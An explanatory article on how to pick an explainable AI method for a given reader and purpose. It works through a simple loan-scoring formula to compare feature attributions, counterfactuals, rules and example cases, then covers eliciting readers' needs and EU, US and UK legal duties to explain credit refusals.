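# Choosing an explainable AI method for a given use: criteria, taxonomies and why no single method is best

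## Four kinds of explanation for one refused loan

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that studies how to show people why a machine learning model gave a particular output. A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past data. A bank, for instance, can fit one to its old loans and use it to score new applicants. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea of XAI to a 1958 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy for systems that reason in a formal language people can follow. The abbreviation dates from 2004 and caught on after DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a paper on the subject.

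Most of the work concerns black-box models, whose workings a person cannot follow by reading them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few terms, is simple enough for its intended reader to follow directly. Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends on its size and its reader. Linear regression is a standard example of an interpretable model, but Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, point out that it becomes hard to understand when it has a large number of features (inputs such as income).

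A black-box model is usually explained post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model is trained. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. Rudin distrusts all post-hoc explanations, arguing that a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases.

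Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation explains one output, while a global explanation describes how the whole model behaves. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2020) use both distinctions in a guide to IBM's explanation software, arguing that no single approach always works best.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods by the kind of explanation the user receives, and illustrates four kinds for data in rows and columns. Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the original input for which the model would give a different output. A rule-based explanation is an if-then statement under which the model always, or nearly always, gives a certain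 output. The fourth kind, the prototype, is a type of example-based explanation, which shows similar, typical or influential cases from the data.

### The lending model

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 15:

**score = 0.5 × income − 0.4 × debt ratio + 2 × years employed**

Income is in thousands a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income spent on debt repayments. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 45 and 2 years of employment. The score is 20 − 18 + 4 = 6, and the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant has an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and 5 years of employment, for a score of 25 − 12 + 10 = 23.

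This model is interpretable, and its three weights already serve as a global explanation. Another year of employment adds 2 points for every applicant. The model is also simple enough that anyone can check a local explanation of the refusal by hand. Even a small neural network is too large to check this way. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes one that predicts law students' grades, also from three inputs, and has 941 weights.

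### Feature attribution

Compared with the average applicant, this applicant lost 5 points for income, 6 for debt ratio and 6 for short employment. These figures are Shapley values. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how a group should divide a joint gain when its members contributed unequally. When the method is applied to a model, the features are the members and the score is the gain.

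The calculation starts from the average applicant's score of 23. It replaces the three features one at a time with the refused applicant's values and measures how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in score from replacing it, taken over all those orders.

Three features have six orders. With income first, then debt ratio, then employment, the score goes from 23 to 18 to 12 to 6. In the reverse order it goes from 23 to 17 to 11 to 6. Employment costs 6 points in both, and the other features also keep their amounts, because the formula merely adds separate terms. The average over orders therefore shrinks to a one-line rule, the weight times the distance from the average:

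- income: 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5
- debt ratio: −0.4 × (45 − 30) = −6
- years employed: 2 × (2 − 5) = −6

The three sum to −17, which is 6 − 23. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives this shortcut for linear models, assuming that the features vary independently. Real borrowers' income and debt are probably somewhat correlated. The paper's full definition accounts for such correlations, so it could give different numbers for the same model.

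The order in which features are changed matters when they interact. Suppose the lender also deducted 4 points from anyone with an income below 45 and a debt ratio above 40. The applicant would score 2. If we start from the average applicant and substitute this applicant's values one at a time, the penalty applies when the second of those two features is changed. It therefore counts against income in half the orders and against the debt ratio in the other half. Each feature's share of the penalty averages 2 points, so the attributions become −7, −8 and −6.

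An average of this kind can hide how much a feature's effect varies from one order to another. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* examines a model's prediction of whether an eight-year-old passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. His age raised the predicted chance of survival in every order the software tried. His fare and ticket class raised it in some orders and lowered it in others, so the chapter recommends caution with their averages.

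The number of orders also grows rapidly with the number of features. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A feature's contribution depends only on which features are already in place, so it is enough to consider 1,024 combinations instead. But thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so software has to estimate the contributions.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input and records the black box's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more. The linear model's weights are the attributions.

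SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, estimates Shapley values by running the model with some features held at the applicant's values and the rest filled in from other cases in the data. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, does this for a sample of feature combinations, then uses a weighted regression to estimate all the scores at once. The weights are chosen so that the result agrees with Shapley's formula.

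Ribeiro and colleagues state that LIME's scores are trustworthy only near the case being explained, because a feature that matters locally may not matter globally, and vice versa. Even so, the scores can expose a bad model. One of their classifiers told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, nearly all of them from the atheism group. Lundberg and Lee support SHAP with a proof that only Shapley values satisfy three properties they consider desirable, though other proofs rule out an attribution method that is best for every purpose.

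### Counterfactual explanation

The applicant is 9 points short. Raising income by 18 thousand, to 58 thousand, would supply them (0.5 × 18 = 9). So would lowering the debt ratio by 22.5 points, to 22.5, or adding 4.5 years of employment, to reach 6.5. Each of these is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues also use a refused loan as their example, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have brought an offer.

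Combinations of smaller changes also work. For example, £6,000 more income, a debt ratio 7.5 points lower and another year and a half of employment add 3 points each to the score. There are infinitely many such combinations, so a method needs a way to decide which is smallest, and pounds can't be compared directly with years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far a typical case lies from the middle of the data, and add up the results.

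If these deviations are 12 thousand for income, 10 points for the debt ratio and 2 years for employment, the higher income is at a distance of 1.5 and the other two changes are each at 2.25, so the applicant is told about income. In a town where incomes vary less, with a deviation of 6 thousand, the same rise in income is at a distance of 3 and becomes the farthest of the three, even though the model is the same.

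The law school experiment showed that a poorly chosen distance measure can produce unrealistic results. When the measure was unscaled and race was limited to the values in the data, the search proposed students with grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Scaling brought the grades back into a normal range.

For a model that nobody can read, the counterfactual search adjusts the input, rather than the weights as in training, until the output reaches the target. It applies a penalty for moving away from the original input. Random starting points yield different solutions, which can give the applicant several options.

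Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations has less force when applied to counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a claim about one input, so running the black box on that input shows whether it is true. Its usefulness to the applicant depends on separate quality criteria.

### Rule-based explanation

The lender always refuses an applicant who has an income of at most 45, a debt ratio of at least 40 and at most 3 years of employment. The highest score such an applicant can reach is 22.5 − 16 + 6 = 12.5, which is below the approval threshold of 15.

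The rule needs all three conditions, because dropping any one would make it cover applicants who get the loan. Without the employment condition, it would cover someone with income 45, debt 40 and employment 5, who scores 16.5. Without the debt condition, it would cover someone with 45, 30 and 3, who also scores 16.5. Without the income condition, it would cover someone with 60, 40 and 3, who scores 20.

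The rule's exact limits are less fixed. The income ceiling could rise to any value below 50 and every applicant under the rule would still be refused, so many true rules fit the same refusal, some broader than others.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes a way to search for such rules in black boxes. The search starts from an empty rule, which covers every case, and adds one condition at a time, choosing the one that seems, from sampled cases, to make the output most predictable. It stops when there is enough evidence that the black box gives the same output for a set share of the cases the rule covers, 95 per cent in the paper's experiments.

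That share is the rule's precision, and its coverage is the proportion of all cases it applies to. When two rules are precise enough, Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with more coverage. They tried the method on a model of 400 decision trees that predicted which loans on the website Lending Club would go bad. A FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less was enough by itself for a prediction of "bad loan". For an applicant between 649 and 699, the rule for "good loan" also needed a condition on the size of the loan. An applicant can follow either rule without arithmetic. However, an anchor with 95 per cent precision can have exceptions, while the rule for the lending formula has none.

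### Example-based explanation

The lender could also show the applicant two past cases, both invented for this purpose.

| | Income | Debt ratio | Years employed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 45 | 2 | 20 − 18 + 4 = 6 | refused |
| Similar case | 42 | 44 | 3 | 21 − 17.6 + 6 = 9.4 | refused |
| Similar case | 48 | 35 | 3 | 24 − 14 + 6 = 16 | approved |

The refused neighbour suggests that the lender treats similar applicants alike, and the approved one shows roughly where the boundary between approval and refusal lies. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay users, distinguishes three kinds of example. A similar example has features like the applicant's, whatever its outcome. A typical example has the same outcome as the applicant, but its features may be quite different. A counterfactual example has similar features but a different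 outcome, so the approved neighbour is both similar and counterfactual.

In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) favour cases taken from the training data because a real case is plausible by definition, whereas an artificial one could include an impossible value, such as a student's grade average of −1.6. They also discuss influential instances, the training cases that most affected the model, which could help a lender trace a strange decision to a faulty training record.

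The weakness of explaining a decision by similar cases is that a person and the model may judge similarity differently. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour makes them similar while the model uses the shape. The same problem arises with the lending formula. An applicant with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 70 and 2 years of employment also scores exactly 6, the same as the refused applicant, yet hardly anyone would consider the two similar. Finding applicants whom the model treats alike, rather than those with similar raw features, requires a distance measure that draws on the model itself, and the literature has not settled which measure is best.

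Prototype methods such as ProtoDash (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) pick a few real cases that together resemble a whole dataset. ProtoDash adds one case at a time, choosing the one that best covers what the earlier choices miss, and gives each chosen case a weight. To explain one decision, the same procedure can pick the few past cases that best represent the applicant.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) sums up the resulting message as "you were classified like these cases", and describes supplementary cases, called criticisms, that the prototypes represent badly. Prototypes may not help someone understand the model itself, because most prototype methods, as Poché and colleagues note, never use it. They summarise the data, so a lender could replace its model and go on showing the same prototypes.

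### What each explanation leaves out

All four explanations are correct for the lending formula, so their differences don't come from errors. The approved neighbour differs from the applicant in income, debt ratio and employment, and an applicant who sees only those two rows cannot tell which difference mattered. The rule gives no information about anyone outside its limits. For example, a person with income 46, debt ratio 45 and employment 2 falls outside the rule by a thousand of income, but scores 9 and is still refused.

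The attributions do not show the applicant what to change. They measure distance from the average applicant's score of 23 and do not take the approval line of 15 into account. An applicant who reads that the debt ratio lowered the score by 6 points might work to bring it down to the average of 30. The new score would be 12, and the lender would refuse again. Bringing employment alone to the average would also give 12, and doing so for income alone would give 11. An attribution of −6 also does not show whether a person can change the feature by next month, as with paying off a debt, or only by waiting.

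The counterfactual has the opposite gap, because it does not show which factor weighed most. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts behind a decision, and that one which leaves a person's race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part. The refused applicant could be misled in a milder way. With the first set of deviations, the closest counterfactual is an income 18 thousand higher. An applicant told only this would reasonably conclude that income was the main problem, but income accounts for 5 of the 17 points, less than either of the other two factors.

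## State who needs the explanation, what they ask and what they will do with it

Whether such gaps matter depends on the reader. An applicant who plans to reapply can manage without knowing which factor weighed most, but an employee checking the refusal for mistakes cannot. Choosing a method therefore begins with the people who will read the explanation. The lender should talk to a few of them and then write a short specification for each kind of reader, with six entries:

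1. who the reader is
2. the question the reader wants answered
3. what the reader will do with the answer
4. how much time the reader has, both to read and to act
5. what the reader knows about lending and about machine learning
6. what a wrong or misleading explanation would cost, and whom

What people will do with an explanation often determines whether it is a good one, but this is easy to leave out. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM, one of whom worked on a tool that warns supply-chain managers of late deliveries. The managers wanted the reason for a warning because their next step depended on it. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem.

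Suppose the lender's instructions are only to "make the decision transparent". The lender could meet them by publishing the three weights, the attributions of −5, −6 and −6, the advice to earn £58,000, the refusal rule or the approved neighbour. The instructions give no basis for choosing among these, and no later test could show that the lender chose wrongly.

Papers on explainable AI methods often don't specify who needs the explanation or what they will do with it. Developers tend to optimise a narrow technical measure and then claim broad uses such as "debugging" or "trust". *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) adds that many of the algorithms were meant for engineers inspecting their own models. Those engineers' knowledge and reasons for asking may be very different from a customer's.

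It is safer to define the problem first, then select methods, then evaluate them. To define the problem, the people who know the methods and the people who will use them agree on a use narrow enough to test. "Debug the lending model" is too broad, but someone can test "find out whether the model penalises a combination of income and debt that isn't in the credit policy" by planting such a penalty in a copy of the model and seeing whether reviewers find it. Defining the problem may also show that a simpler tool would do. For example, a manager who only wants to know which decisions to double-check might need just the model's confidence estimate for each one.

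### From the question to the kind of explanation

The question narrows the choice of method more directly than the other five entries. *Questioning the AI* treats an explanation as an answer to a question, and collects typical questions in a "question bank". The paper first listed the questions that existing methods could answer, then checked the list against what the 20 designers had heard from users. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the bank's categories covered 124 of them. The paper set aside 22 of the other 46 as peculiar to one product. The rest led to additions, such as questions about how the system changes over time and what its terms mean. The designers were speaking for their users, so the bank is a second-hand record of what people ask.

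In 2021, Liao and colleagues turned the question bank into a guide that matches each type of question with kinds of explanation. For the refused applicant, the guide gives the following.

| Question | The applicant's version | Kinds of explanation that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | Why did I get this result? | Feature attribution; a rule that covers the case; similar cases with the same outcome |
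| Why not? | Why wasn't I approved? | Counterfactual explanation; the features that guarantee a refusal; typical approved cases |
| How to be that? | What would get me approved? | Counterfactual explanation; a similar case that was approved |
| How to still be this? | What could change and leave me refused? | A rule or a range for each feature; a different-looking case that was also refused |
| What if? | What if I earned £50,000? | The model's output for the changed input (here 11, still a refusal) |
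| How, overall? | How does the lender score people? | Global feature attribution, rules or a decision tree; for this model, the formula |

"How to still be this" is a natural question for a borrower who was approved, but not for one who was refused. The approved neighbour scored 16 and would stay approved until their income fell below £46,000. Three more categories in the question bank cover the training data, the output and the model's performance. Documentation usually answers those questions, so they don't call for an explanation method.

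*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) uses a similar list: how, why, why-not, what-if, how-to and what-else. Its "how-to" corresponds to "how to be that", and its "what-else" is a request for other inputs that produce the same or a similar output. The list has nothing that corresponds to "how to still be this".

The two schemes also differ on "why not" questions. Mohseni and colleagues say feature attribution is commonly used to answer them, but several of the IBM designers found it inadequate. One, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, complained that LIME would attribute a poor forecast to a pair of trousers being boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would have done better. The lending model supports the designers' view, because an applicant who asks "why not" wants to know about the approval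 line, which the model's attributions leave out.

The guide allows three kinds of explanation for "why" questions but doesn't settle which to use. That choice depends on why the person is asking, as a hospital project run by Liao and colleagues illustrates. The team was designing a tool to predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned admission. Interviewers asked nine doctors and research nurses how they already judged risk, and then what they would want to ask an AI that did it. For each question, the interviewers also asked why the person would ask it and what a good answer would look like.

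The nine participants asked 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to lower the risk, five asked about the training data and four about the model's performance. The follow-ups showed that they asked "why" for at least four reasons: to learn something new about the patient, to find the next step in treatment, to decide whether the case deserved more time, or to judge whether the prediction was reliable. The team chose feature attribution to answer "why" because the participants kept talking about risk factors.

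To answer "how to lower the risk", the team chose a method that lists the features whose change would most reduce the predicted risk. The first design listed past emergency visits. This answered the question correctly, but doctors can't undo past visits, so it failed the requirement that they be able to act on the answer. One participant had already warned against such advice: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers then barred the method from suggesting features that can't be changed, and the designers linked the rest to practical help, such as an order form for a pneumonia vaccine.

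The team found this fault by checking its design against the written requirements before going back to the doctors, which is a good reason to write requirements down. The case is weaker evidence for the process as a whole, because the team included several XAI researchers and the company kept the final system and the last round of user research confidential.

### Constraints the question leaves out

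Two readers with the same question may still need different methods, because one has less time or is not allowed to see other customers' data. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, propose two forms to identify such differences. One, a needs card that a data scientist fills in with the reader's help, covers the business process, the reader's role and background, the information wanted, and the constraints on the explanation. The other, an "ID card" for each method, lists the models and data it works with, the explanation it produces, how to use it, and properties of the procedure such as computing time and faithfulness.

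The questionnaire that goes with the needs card contains several questions that could rule out a method for the lender:

- May the explanation show other people's cases? If not, the lender can't use real past applicants.
- May it approximate the model? If not, LIME is out.
- Must the suggested changes be realistic? If so, the lender needs a counterfactual method that can exclude some changes.
- Should similar applicants get similar explanations? If so, a method that relies on random sampling needs checking first.

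Vermeire and colleagues keep the forms separate because earlier templates mixed what a method does with the needs it might meet. "Protects privacy", for instance, could mean hiding the model, a feature or other customers' records, and a method may do one without the others. They also do not think anyone can draw up a general table matching needs to properties, because whether an explanation is simple enough depends on its length, format and the features it mentions, and a single property can affect several needs.

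They advise analysing each case afresh and recording the choice and its drawbacks. That is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part to the analyst's judgement. Vermeire and colleagues presented the forms as work in progress and had not yet used them to match methods to the needs they were collecting. Taxonomies and decision trees such as IBM's narrow the list of methods further, but include fewer questions about the reader.

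### Three readers of the lending model

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) organises the task around who needs the explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. The paper objects to choosing a method on technical grounds for a generic user, and sorts the people who need explanations into four groups. Developers build the system, operators such as doctors or bankers use its outputs, validators such as auditors check it, and subjects are the people its decisions affect. The lending example includes three of these groups, and its entries are invented but plausible.

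| | Refused applicant | Loan officer | Model validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can I change within six months to get this loan? | Which facts pulled this score down, so that I can check them? | Does the model penalise anything the credit policy doesn't mention? |
| Action | Make the change and reapply | Correct the file or confirm the refusal | Approve the model or send it back |
| Time | Ten minutes to read, six months to act | Three minutes a file | Two weeks |
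| Expertise | Own finances, no statistics | Lending, little machine learning | Statistics and machine learning |
| Cost of a wrong explanation | Months of effort, then another refusal | A mistake in the file goes unnoticed | A fault affects every later applicant |

The applicant's specification points to a counterfactual explanation, and the deadline changes its content. Another six months of employment will add 1 point. The applicant would still need 8 more, and could get them by lowering the debt ratio from 45 to 25, which would bring the score to 15 (20 − 10 + 5). Without the deadline, the lender would have named a ratio of 22.5 or recommended the £18,000 rise in income. A ratio of 25 may still be out of reach in six months, but 32.5 is enough if the applicant can wait two years.

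Feature attribution serves the loan officer better. The scores of −5, −6 and −6 show that all three facts mattered about equally, so the officer should check each one against the documents. Suppose the file left out an earlier job and the applicant has worked for seven years. The score is then 20 − 18 + 14 = 16, and the refusal was a mistake. With the applicant's counterfactual, the officer would have checked only the debt ratio.

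The validator needs a global explanation. Suppose the model contains the earlier 4-point penalty for combining a low income with a high debt ratio. The applicant's attributions split the penalty between the two features, so they don't show that a separate penalty exists. A validator can see the penalty by reading the model's formula, but with a black-box model they need a method that shows how features interact.

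A job title isn't enough to specify the explanation someone needs. The IBM designers reported that people tend to ask about a system's data and output when they start using it, and about particular decisions when a result surprises them. A loan officer in the first week of using a system may therefore need an explanation closer to the validator's. Dhar and colleagues call their matches between readers and methods starting points. They list SHAP as suited to developers and validators, but in their own example they choose it for a hospital doctor judging whether a heart patient is likely to be readmitted. They justify the choice by translating the scores into a ranked bar chart and a plain-English sentence.

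In the same thought experiment, a technically sound design made for the doctor gives the patient no explanation. And if poorer patients are readmitted more often because they have worse access to medicine, a chart that lists "prior hospitalisations" as a risk factor presents a social disadvantage as a medical fact. A lender that writes a specification only for its own staff similarly leaves the applicant without an explanation, which the law may require.

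### When readers cannot say what they need

People who need an explanation often don't know what they want to ask. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) describes a bias in each of the obvious ways of finding out. People tend to accept a particular explanation if offered it, since accepting seems to have no downside, while an open question requires them to imagine what they might have wanted. In a pilot study described in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), lay users of an AI planning system struggled to think of questions even with the system in front of them, and asked only a narrow range.

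One way to find out what people need explained is to ask them about a concrete task. In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2026) gave 13 employees of a German electricity company step-by-step written descriptions of 12 tasks in two computer programs and asked them to note where they would want an explanation. The notes contained 153 needs, of which 105 concerned a grid-design program the company had only recently introduced and 48 concerned the familiar Microsoft Teams. The programs were ordinary software, and the study didn't compare the notes with the needs that arise in actual use. Still, a lender could do the same before building anything, by taking a few people through the refusal letter, the phone call to the branch and the second application.

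Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found problems with showing everyone every explanation and letting them pick. They interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning. The participants read about an applicant for a higher credit-card limit and saw three explanations one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would respond to changes in each feature. The participants then had to say which features mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what would raise the score to 50.

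No single explanation could answer all four questions, but the participants rarely noticed when an answer was missing. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important, which could lead the refused applicant to blame income. Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct such errors. Some participants stuck with the explanation they liked best and took the others as confirmation.

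Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users when the explanation on the screen can't answer their question, says why, and supplies one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who later answered questions without the chatbot's help. Participants who had seen only a feature attribution recognised 28.7 per cent of the questions it could not answer. The figure was 49.7 per cent when the chatbot had pointed out the limits, and 65.7 per cent when it had also supplied a suitable explanation.

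During the practice phase, 77.5 per cent of the questions participants asked the chatbot went beyond the explanation displayed. That fits the objection that nobody can foresee every need, but the figure is probably inflated because each participant had to ask at least ten questions, and a single chart may not give people that much to ask about.

A conversation can thus meet some needs that a specification fails to foresee. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) argues that even a faithful explanation can fail its user if it leaves no room for follow-up questions. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that static explanations, which leave no such room, are still predominant.

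But a chatbot also needs a specification. Someone has to choose which explanation appears first, decide which others are available, and write down what each one cannot answer, as Xuan and colleagues did for theirs. The lender can start with the applicant's specification, log the questions people ask, and revise the specification when the same question keeps going unanswered. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* proposes an interface that suggests questions, which could help applicants who don't know what to ask. The lender could take its first suggestions from the question bank, beginning with "What would get me approved?"

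## What law and regulators require an explanation to contain

In the European Union and the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant certain information, and the wording of each legal duty suits some kinds of explanation better than others. Before comparing methods, the lender should find out which duties apply and add them to the applicant's specification.

### The GDPR right to meaningful information

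The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person facing such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the firm gave her a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information was wrong.

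An expert appointed by that court thought the firm should give the customer her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the information.

The Court of Justice instead required the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, concisely and intelligibly enough for her to understand which data it used and to contest the result. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself. The firm cannot refuse to give an explanation because the calculation is complex. However, the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far changes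 in her personal data would have altered the result.

Such a statement is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court offered it as one acceptable form but did not require it. A single counterfactual may also disclose too little. An applicant told only that an income of 58,000 would have led to approval does not learn that the lender also used the debt ratio and employment. A safer explanation would give, for each of the three factors, a change that would have been enough for approval.

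The judgment leaves some doubt about whether the lender could send only its formula. A formula with three terms is hardly complex, but an applicant unfamiliar with weighted sums would still need the result in plain words.

The words "actually applied" also matter for post-hoc methods, although the Court did not discuss such methods. An approximation that misdescribes the model could fail for the same reason as Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting", which was easy to understand but apparently untrue. A counterfactual is easier to defend because the lender can keep the model's output for the changed input as evidence.

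Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company cannot refuse an explanation on that ground alone. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which makes it harder for a lender to use real past applicants as examples.

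Counterfactuals reveal less about a model than its formula does, but they can still reveal the lending model's relative weights. An applicant who is told what change in each of the three features would be enough on its own to change the decision can work out these weights, because all three changes are worth the same number of points.

### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts separate duties on the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions and make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 86, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, requires the deployer to give a person seriously affected by a decision a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A lender that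 buys its scoring model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is usually also the provider.

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 covers any decision that the deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If a loan officer reviews the system's score before confirming a refusal, the applicant may have a claim only under Article 86. The explanation would have to describe how the officer used the score, which attributions and counterfactuals do not show.

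In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the consultancy usd, includes creditworthiness assessments among those uses. In December 2026, therefore, the provider of a credit-scoring system is not yet required to provide the information in Article 13.

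It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, places it in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention. The amended text, reprinted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026, so going by the text, the right to an explanation already applies.

An applicant may still be unable to use Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III takes effect, unless the design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, it would exempt every private lender's current scoring system until December 2027, and for longer if the system stays unchanged. A lender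 planning a new system should design for Article 86 anyway, since a significant redesign after that date would end the exemption.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

American law places a narrower and more detailed duty on lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to tell an applicant about a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that they have the right to request them within 60 days.

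*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can state "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

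Lenders may choose how to select the reasons, and the commentary describes two acceptable methods. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and report the largest shortfalls. For the lending formula, this is the same calculation that gave the attributions of −5 for income and −6 each for debt ratio and employment, so income ranks below the other two.

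The other method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose that group averages an income of 48, a debt ratio of 35 and 3 years of employment, the same as the approved neighbour. The shortfalls are then 4 points for income, 4 for debt ratio and 2 for employment. In a notice with two reasons, the lender would name debt ratio and employment under the first method, but income and debt ratio under this one. The model and the applicant are the same, so the reasons differ only because of the baseline, the group the lender compares the applicant with.

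A lender may also use any other method that gives "substantially similar" results. Similarity is easy to check for a formula that assigns separate points to each factor. A black-box model has no such points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a feature attribution method and be ready to defend the estimate. The ranking of reasons can also be unstable, so the lender should test it before sending a notice.

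Attribution scores are the wrong source of reasons when the model's score did not decide the case. If the lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy. If a score falls in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately describe the refusal. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

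The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports the Bureau's view that guidance is generally non-binding. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), the July 2026 edition of its manual for examiners, still includes the duty. The Bureau's April 2026 changes to Regulation B concerned other subjects, such as whether a lender can break the law through discriminatory effects without intent. Lenders no longer have the Bureau's plainest statement about complex models, but a notice with inaccurate reasons still violates Regulation B.

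### The British regulator's six types

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a broader view of what an explanation is. Its six types are:

- **rationale:** why the system led to this decision
- **responsibility:** who is answerable for it
- **data:** what data the decision used
- **fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid discrimination
- **safety and performance:** how accurate, reliable and secure the system is
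- **impact:** how the organisation considered the system's effects on people

The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* advises organisations to begin with rationale and responsibility explanations, which nearly every decision requires. They should then rank the other types of explanation by the standards and expectations of their sector and by how the decision could affect the person. A system that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer needs much less explanation than one that sorts patients in critical care. The ICO puts fairness next for a tool that filters job applications, because past discrimination may have shaped the data, and safety and performance next for a tool that helps radiologists find cancer.

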